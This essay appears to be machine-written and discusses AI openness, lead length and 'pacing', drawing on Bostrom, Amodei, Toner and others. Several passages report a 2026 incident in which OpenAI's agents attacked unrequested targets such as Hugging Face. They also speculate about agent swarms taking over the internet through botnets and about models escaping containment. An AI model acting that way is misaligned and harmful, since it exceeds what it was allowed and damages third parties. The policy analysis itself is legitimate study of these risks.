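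The first commenter also complained that the essay never quantified the harm, and asked whether it amounted to 100 victims a year. The authors cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online. That suggests a larger problem than the commenter imagined, but the study counted deepfakes rather than victims, and it predates the new image generators, so it can't show what they added.

Later figures have the same weakness. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai hosted almost 35,000 modified "deepfake" models, most of them sexual. This count is good evidence of demand, but not of how many images were made, because one model may produce thousands or none.

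One reader who had used Stable Diffusion for a week found realistic deepfakes very time-consuming to make and thought Photoshop was probably easier. The authors replied, correctly, that the danger lay in add-ons and better interfaces. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, could teach a model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs. Kamachee and colleagues regard such tools as the last step towards widespread abuse.

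### Bostrom on openness

Five years earlier, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considered the related question of whether AI developers should publish their methods and code as soon as they can. His main concern was the long-term risk from AI far more capable than humans. If developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer.

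If a finished system needs six more months of work to make it safe, a team that does this work in a close race may lose its lead to a less careful one. It may also fall behind if its safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more teams are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom also gives a simple model of how publication changes who can compete. Suppose a system requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at an average rate of *r* per year. If a team of *n* researchers works for *y* years, its chance of finding all the ideas is:

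P(success) = (1 − e^(−r × n × y))^k

For example, suppose *r* is 0.1 and everyone has one year. If the system needs three ideas, a lone researcher has a chance of about 1 in 1,160, and a team of ten has about 1 in 4. If others have published two of the ideas, only one remains, and the lone researcher's chance rises to about 10 percent and the team's to about 63 percent. The team was about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, and is now less than 7 times as likely.

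Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. For example, it ignores the cost of computing. Still, it supports the claim that originators are few, though it also implies that they may not stay few if they publish most of what they know.

In their 2022 essay, Casper and his co-authors agree with Bostrom that copying makes it harder for a careful leader to keep others safe. They disagree about whether anyone should seek such a lead. Bostrom thinks it gives a developer useful slack, which it could use to work on safety or reach a global agreement. Casper and his co-authors don't trust a few executives with that much power. Bostrom does see a benefit in openness, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but he thinks the political effects of a closer race are bad overall for preventing a catastrophe.

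In 2017 he also expected almost any increase in openness to do more good than harm in the near term, because more people could use the technology. He suggested that a developer might be open at first and stop when the risks became serious. But if it can stop whenever it likes, rivals have little reason to believe its promise to share the benefits.

Bostrom distinguishes between openness about methods and openness about capabilities. If a developer announces what its systems can do, governments and the public have more time to prepare. Casper and his co-authors worry that the same announcement shows followers what is possible. Bostrom partly recognises this problem, citing a simple race model in which openness about capabilities makes the race worse. A developer could inform only selected audiences, but any of them might leak the news.

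He has fewer doubts about sharing safety techniques, which he considers clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outside researchers may be especially helpful here, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its performance.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of the delay often borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers publish software flaws so that others can fix them.

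Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software flaws is misleading. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and software that detects fakes might have to monitor ordinary calls and would raise false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the wider benefits of science, so their conclusion alone doesn't settle whether to publish.

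In their framework, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. New ideas mainly help experts, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't pay for training.

The weakest-link argument is less convincing for DALL-E 2 because OpenAI's paper was useful only to developers with the skill and money to train a model. Most would-be abusers could not use it, so the waiting list still kept them out until Stability AI had paid to train a model and released the weights.

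Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set aside the objection that someone else would have done it, and to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That gives a developer a reason for restraint even when its rivals are close, but no reason to expect them to follow. The 2022 essay's reply to the same objection, that restraint would have gained time, is a prediction and could be wrong.

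They also advise researchers to judge a whole line of work instead of a single paper, because later improvements may make a harmless result dangerous. One of their examples is image generation research, which people could later use to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. By that standard, OpenAI should have considered sexual deepfakes before publishing even GLIDE, the forerunner of DALL-E 2.

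## The view that a long lead buys time for safety

Bostrom's idea that a careful leader could use its lead for safety work has since become a policy proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He and others with similar views see a lead as time the leader can use for testing, security or slower development, so they want governments to protect the lead and, if possible, lengthen it.

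### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for writing in September 2026. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the website Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

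He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now thought current models could teach researchers a great deal. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, developers could use that time to greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

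By *pacing*, Amodei means deliberately slowing development to leave time for safety work, without halting it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports that the evaluators would get a desk, a pass and a company laptop, and could publish their findings without the company's approval.
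2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. For example, once a model could escape ordinary containment, its developer would need a certificate before going further. Because such an agreement between competitors could look like a cartel, Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption from antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

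A second part followed on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted more than extra time and replied that Congress should ban any AI too powerful for humans to control.

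### How a lead limits a slowdown

The second step has a limit. In a passage that the researcher Zilan Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that if companies in democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

Suppose two countries develop AI at the same speed and one is six months ahead. The leader then slows down and the follower does not.

| Leader's new speed | Months until the follower draws level | Total delay to the leader's progress by then |
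|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the old speed | 24 | 6 months |
| Half the old speed | 12 | 6 months |
| Full stop | 6 | 6 months |

If a leader with a six-month lead works at half speed for a year, it makes six months' worth of progress and the follower draws level. The leader can spread the delay over a longer period, but it falls behind if the delay totals more than six months.

The limit is less exact in practice, because the follower may slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones that a US slowdown would also slow them. If so, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead suggests.

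Even so, by Amodei's own figures, the American lead is at best barely long enough to provide the extra year or two he hopes for. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in the second part that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept its pace, the United States would use up its whole lead to gain a year at most. He therefore needs a longer lead, a follower that also slows down, or an agreement with China.

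### A company's lead and a country's lead

A company that slows down alone has much less time for safety work, because its closest rival is usually in the same country. Amodei puts the leading American developers no more than a few months apart. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial". Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of a 6- to 12-month lead over China.

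One company's restraint also does little to slow frontier AI development while others continue. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay gave it more time to secure and test its own model, but gave governments little extra time to prepare for advanced AI in general.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why AI companies keep racing. Every company might prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but each fears losing ground if it slows down alone. If a binding agreement slowed all American companies equally, none would lose ground to another, and only the country's lead over China would limit the slowdown.

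People who argue for a long lead often switch between a country's lead and a company's lead. Keeping advanced chips out of China may protect the American lead, but it doesn't put Anthropic further ahead of OpenAI. A country can keep its lead whichever of its companies is in front, so the case for a national lead doesn't give any one company a reason to race for first place.

### The case for chip controls

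A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Speeding up brings dangerous capabilities closer, which is a drawback for anyone worried about safety. The leader could plan to slow down later, when it has better models to study, but it might not keep to that plan. The measures Amodei favours mostly slow the follower. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation.

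Anthropic has long treated chips as the top priority. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) said access to advanced chips was the one point he wanted senators to remember. In January 2026, Amodei argued that China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. He saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during that period (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028 and warned that an authoritarian victory might depend on American computing power.

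Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains how the controls work. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for the most advanced chips, and since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have stopped it from selling them to China. AI chips also need very fast memory. China can't make enough of it, and US rules have barred its sale there since December 2024. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

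Yet it has only about 16 times as much in use, largely because China gets American chips by other routes. Rodriguez expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies bought more than a million graphics cards that fell just below the export limits, and smugglers have relabelled restricted chips. Renting is the largest route, since the rules allow a Chinese company to use chips in a data centre abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

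Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If closing these routes deprived China of two-thirds of its computing power, the American advantage in computing would triple. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so tripling the advantage adds about half as much time as multiplying it by ten, or roughly 6 to 12 months. This estimate is generous because new controls can't recall chips China already has, and Chinese developers would look for substitutes.

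Some evidence suggests that enforcement works. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the US government threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But some of that trade may have moved elsewhere, and Chinese companies can still rent servers that stay in Malaysia.

Critics say that capable Chinese models prove chip controls have failed. Rodriguez replies that China would be closer to the frontier without the controls, although this is hard to test. Researchers estimate that China's disadvantage in computing power alone should put it about 13 months behind, but its models trail by only six and a half months. Rodriguez attributes the smaller gap to distillation, in which developers train their models on the answers of a rival's model. If she is right, chip controls work better when developers can also prevent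 distillation.

### Protecting the models

Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but denies that it ever sought a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026). It wants to stop rivals from learning from its products without permission, and does not object to developers giving their own models away.

Theft would shorten a lead much more abruptly, since whoever copies a model's weights has its capabilities at once. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. This rule would slow the leader but also protect its lead. Without the rule, a company could spend months testing a new model that a thief was already using.

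The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, includes a longer lead in a wider plan. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, published in August 2026, its researchers Fist and Khan write that slowing down could mean redirecting resources rather than leaving them idle. The government would first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would steer it away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

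The follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives two reasons for extending the lead over China: more time to manage risks and more influence in international negotiations. Because they aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, they look for policies that would have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small, and that don't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

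One recommendation from Fist and colleagues could shorten the lead. They want companies to publish more about how AI improves, as OpenAI did when it described GPT-3 in detail in 2020, but followers might also learn from what is published. They reply that leading developers in both countries probably understand the general science already, and that companies could keep their latest breakthroughs secret. General science and breakthroughs may be hard to tell apart, especially when a minor finding turns out to be what a follower was missing.

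### The open letter

On 28 July 2026, about six weeks before Amodei's first essay, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by then (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), and the number soon passed 1,300. The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

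The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and said the world might have to slow down at some point. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to build the means to coordinate in advance, because it will be too late to build them once they are needed.

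An international agreement to slow down could avoid the limit that Amodei describes. If China slowed down as much as the United States, the American lead would stay the same and both could slow for as long as they agreed. But each would have to trust the other or be able to check that it had slowed. Amodei also wants such an agreement, but he places it last and relies on the American lead in the meantime. Fist and colleagues would invest now in ways to verify that countries keep their promises, so they treat a longer lead and an agreement as complementary.

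### How large a lead would be enough

In December 2026, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued that no lead ever seems to be enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her they would be more comfortable with slowing down if stricter chip controls and action against distillation put the United States further ahead. When she asked how far ahead it would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from current policy that the answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei's essay also says that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

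A lead gives a country time to slow down only if the country is willing to let the lead shrink. A country that is nine months ahead and insists on staying at least six months ahead can slow down by three months. If it raises that minimum whenever its lead grows, it never has time to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". His position has the same effect, because someone who believes it has little reason to give up any of the lead before the race is over.

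Qian thinks anxiety about China keeps the minimum high. People who see that Chinese models are behind still point to other strengths that might help China catch up, such as generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. She argues that power is of limited use without advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She thinks neither advantage would let China overtake the United States during a slowdown.

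She is right that a plan to use a lead needs a number. Her psychological explanation is less certain, because people may also want a margin for error. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead at two to three months, compared with Rodriguez's six and a half and Amodei's six to twelve. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If the lead might be as short as two months, a government has good reason to be careful, but it could still say in advance which measure it would use and how large a margin it wanted.

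Amodei's partial reply, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten goes further, arguing that safety rules would cost too little to affect the race. Both replies work for modest measures such as testing, but they don't show that the United States would ever consider its lead long enough to allow the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

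### Whether widening a lead provokes the rival

Efforts to get further ahead may also make China race harder. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues and that democracies need enough capability to deter an attack. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The more decisive people believe such an advantage to be, the more reason China has to prevent it.

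China's early response was hostile. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). That suggests his proposal made cooperation harder, although a newspaper's criticism doesn't show that Chinese developers sped up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that talk of a race has already damaged international cooperation and may rest on a misreading of China's priorities.

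Supporters of a long lead expect it to help with negotiations. Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would improve America's position if it ever sought a treaty. Selling China more chips probably would not remove its wish for independence in chips. When the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

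But export controls give the United States bargaining power only if it is willing to relax them in return for something, so a government that wants the largest possible lead has little to offer. If Astral Codex Ten is right that the Chinese don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, there is also a risk that American warnings about the winner dominating the world will persuade them to join a race they aren't yet running.

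### Whether a company would spend its lead on safety

A commercial leader can also use its time to win customers. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. A company under pressure from shareholders might accept help in protecting its lead and then put off the slowdown.

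Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. That weakens the case for staying in front, since Anthropic's attempts to lead encourage other companies to race.

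Other companies have commercial reasons to oppose Amodei's policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warns that China is just behind the United States and argues for selling it more chips, which Nvidia makes. Anthropic would itself gain from a crackdown on rivals that copy its models. These interests don't show which policy is right, but they are a reason to check each company's claims against independent evidence.

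Embedded evaluators could report whether a company uses its time as promised, but they couldn't make it slow down, so Amodei wants a legal limit. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on its successors, except for safety research. Amodei has asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A company would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress, because it could keep using its older models during the wait.

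The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei doesn't say who would watch the regulator, and that established companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. A uniform waiting period partly answers him, because it gives officials less discretion than a power to approve each model. But the power to extend the waiting period would restore much of that discretion.

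## The view that capabilities should be allowed to spread

Many advocates of open AI think short leads are good, because rivals that catch up quickly push prices down and stop any one company or country from controlling the technology. Others are less enthusiastic but expect capabilities to spread whatever governments do. Both groups would rather police harmful uses and strengthen society's defences than protect the first mover's lead.

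Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put forward a moderate version of this view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore propose supplementing these controls with measures that reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

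### What open weights allow

People who have a model's weights can decide how it should behave. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the main benefits of openness. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer.

Outside researchers need a model's weights for several kinds of safety and security work. They also need to repeat experiments later, which is impossible if the company has retired the model. Some studies require a model without safety filters. For example, one team wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most hosted models would have suppressed.

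Kapoor and colleagues cite Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, among those who made a similar case in 2023. Some of the paper's authors worked for companies with an interest in open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that weights don't reveal the training data, and that developers of open models usually can't learn from users' conversations. They also acknowledge that open models do little about the small number of companies that supply chips and computing.

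A July 2026 incident gave advocates a stronger example. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. These restrictions are meant to stop attackers, but they also hindered Hugging Face's defense. Developers could reduce this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, but a company that hasn't been approved when an attack begins may not have time to apply.

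### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues want critics of open models to measure *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. Their method has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
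4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though this didn't make the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They considered it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They considered it considerable for fake intimate images. Open models let unskilled people make such images of a specific person, as happened after the release of Stable Diffusion, and good defences were hard to find.

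Their cybersecurity judgement may be out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This shows that attackers find open models useful, but to assess marginal risk, researchers would also have to ask whether the hackers could have carried out the attacks without one.

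*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm a model will do, because users may later remove its safeguards through further training.

Marginal risk also depends on what is already available. If ten developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk, even if the ten releases together add a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues don't present their method as a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

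### Liang Wenfeng on prices and imitation

Competition between developers has made AI much cheaper. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, V2, and charged 1 yuan per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) to use it. That was about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices.

In a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had lowered its price because its costs fell while it was exploring new model designs. One design cut a model's memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount. This price war therefore began with an original idea, and competitors then passed the benefit on to their own customers.

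Asked whether rivals would quickly copy the design DeepSeek had published, Liang replied that keeping technology closed protects a company only temporarily, and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that could keep innovating. He added that "there are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." His example was Nvidia. Its chips are easy to copy in theory, but it stays ahead because a new team needs years to reach the next generation.

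Liang also criticized imitation. He said the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, not the one or two years people often cited, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave a similar reason for banning his AI staff from distilling other companies' models. DeepSeek began partly as a follower. According to the newsletter's unnamed source, it was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis until ChatGPT convinced Liang that language models were promising.

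Giving away weights hasn't stopped DeepSeek from earning money. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay to use the models on its servers, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which discusses leaked minutes of a July 2026 meeting with investors. Liang seemed to assume that future AI would be open, with China driving down its price while the United States kept the lead in capability for now. His arguments show why a follower would choose openness, but not whether openness is safe. The dangers of advanced AI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

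### Openness as a lead of its own

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, questions whether the United States is simply ahead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he defines a lead by what people can do with a product. The United States leads if a skilled user can complete some tasks with an American model but not with a Chinese one. By the same definition, China leads where a user needs both strong performance and the freedom to run the model without the developer's permission.

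Other countries' choices support his view. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by a government programme, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A model can therefore be months behind the frontier and still be the best choice for a government that wants to adapt it.

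This kind of lead is also temporary, since an American company can end it by releasing comparable weights. People who argue for a long American lead are worried about who first gets capabilities that could cause a disaster, and this kind of lead has no bearing on that.

### Whether a long lead concentrates power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the political argument in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks that hoping a single powerful group will be benevolent has historically worked out poorly. He also doubts that any one superintelligent system could serve everyone, because people disagree about what a good life is. He would rather distribute AI widely and let people and institutions keep each other in check.

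He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, while wide access would let everyone repair their systems.

The comparison fits cyberattacks less well than trials. A lawsuit has two sides and a judge, but a hacker can choose the least protected of many targets. Kapoor and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

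Zuckerberg partly answers this by saying that defenders such as the police and the military will have more computing power, and sometimes more advanced models. His plan therefore also depends on the right institutions holding a lead. He also wants companies to give governments early versions of new models during training, so that engineers can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the models.

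A company can give people wide access to its AI without releasing the weights. Meta plans to offer free versions of its AI to billions of people, but it would keep control of any version it hosts. The essay makes a clearer case for open weights than for Meta's claim that its own leadership would favour individuals.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that nobody can keep a dangerous capability scarce indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at a *frontier target*, which is whatever the most advanced systems can do at a given time, from policies aimed at a *fixed-capability target*, which is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid.

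Frontier systems keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford them. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner says that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A ban would therefore have to cover more and more people, becoming more intrusive and less effective.

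She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough to build one. Real nuclear weapons still need enriched uranium, which is scarce and relatively easy to track. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

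Toner instead proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might help power companies improve their security, build new defensive software with the best models, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

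Better forecasts and tests can lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start sooner, even before a capability appears. Developers can also lengthen it by delaying open releases. Toner supports limited delays of this kind but objects to treating permanent restriction as the goal.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how short a buffer might be. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work on 7 April 2026, six weeks after giving it to its own employees. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to cyber capabilities, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

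| Start of defensive work | Buffer if the match comes on 7 August | Buffer if it comes on 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February (internal use) | about 5½ months | about 8½ months |
| 7 April (restricted launch) | 4 months | 7 months |

Suppose a water company uses the model to find a serious flaw on 7 May, and its supplier needs two months to write a repair. The repair is ready on 7 July, a month before the earliest date on which attackers could have an open model. But if the company can install it only during maintenance the following January, attackers with an open model have between two and five months to exploit the flaw. Starting in February would help the company search for flaws, but it would still have to wait until January to install the repair.

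The dates are only illustrative, because the institute's estimate describes models in general. scaling01's forecast of eight to nine months for two Chinese labs would move the date to December or January. Some followers are also extending the buffer. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, though further training may restore some of those abilities in an open model. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

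### When defence takes longer than the lag

A buffer of a few months is enough to repair much software, but not to replace old industrial equipment or develop a vaccine against an unknown disease. If a defence takes three years and the capability spreads in seven months, people have little protection for almost two and a half years. More urgency might shorten the work, but some steps, such as testing a vaccine, take a minimum amount of time.

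Developers also can't recall weights if a release proves to be a mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, nobody can reliably detect their use in developing weapons of mass destruction.

Advocates of openness often reply that the danger is smaller than it looks. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, and suggest that information may not be the main obstacle. Zuckerberg says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. Neither point is very reassuring about newer models. Attacks may have been rare because few people had the skill, and Toner quotes a later report in which OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices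 create known biological threats.

Toner's own reply is more convincing because it accepts the danger. She argues that if a capability will spread anyway, the years before defences are ready will be dangerous under any policy, and governments would do better to shorten that period than to rely on a ban that will fail. She admits that this might not be enough, and doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together.

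This reply justifies preparing for spread, but not hurrying it. When defence is slow, an extra year before the weights come out helps even if the capability eventually spreads. Toner largely agrees, and notes that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. She also thinks chip controls can work for frontier targets, and doesn't apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control. On these points she is closer to supporters of a long lead than to Zuckerberg.

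### Developers who have closed their best models

Several companies that once favoured openness have since become less open. Liang's interviewer pointed out that by 2024 both OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved from open towards closed models. Meta released its Llama models openly for years, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta kept the weights of its next main model, Muse Spark, private.

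Meta then partly reversed itself in October 2026 by releasing Muse Spark Open, which can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions extra safety training for the open version. Safety was probably not the only reason for the earlier retreat, since Business Standard attributes the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4.

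Alibaba, by contrast, has moved away from open weights for its flagship models. In August 2026 it promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its flagship, and charged overseas customers $2 per million input tokens for the hosted version (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it kept the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, private and charged $1.50 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The lower price suggests that competition can keep AI cheap even when a developer withholds the weights of its best model. Alibaba still plans to offer smaller versions of the series (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*).

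Ding and Anderson link Alibaba's decision to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The proposal might also restrict overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not become closed, and it has openly released all its models since R1, but under such a rule he might no longer be able to make that choice.

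## How long leads have lasted

Since early 2024, a model that reached the top of a leading index of AI capability has typically stayed there for about seven weeks. The best open-weight models have usually trailed the frontier by three to seven months, depending on the test and the period.

### Time at the top

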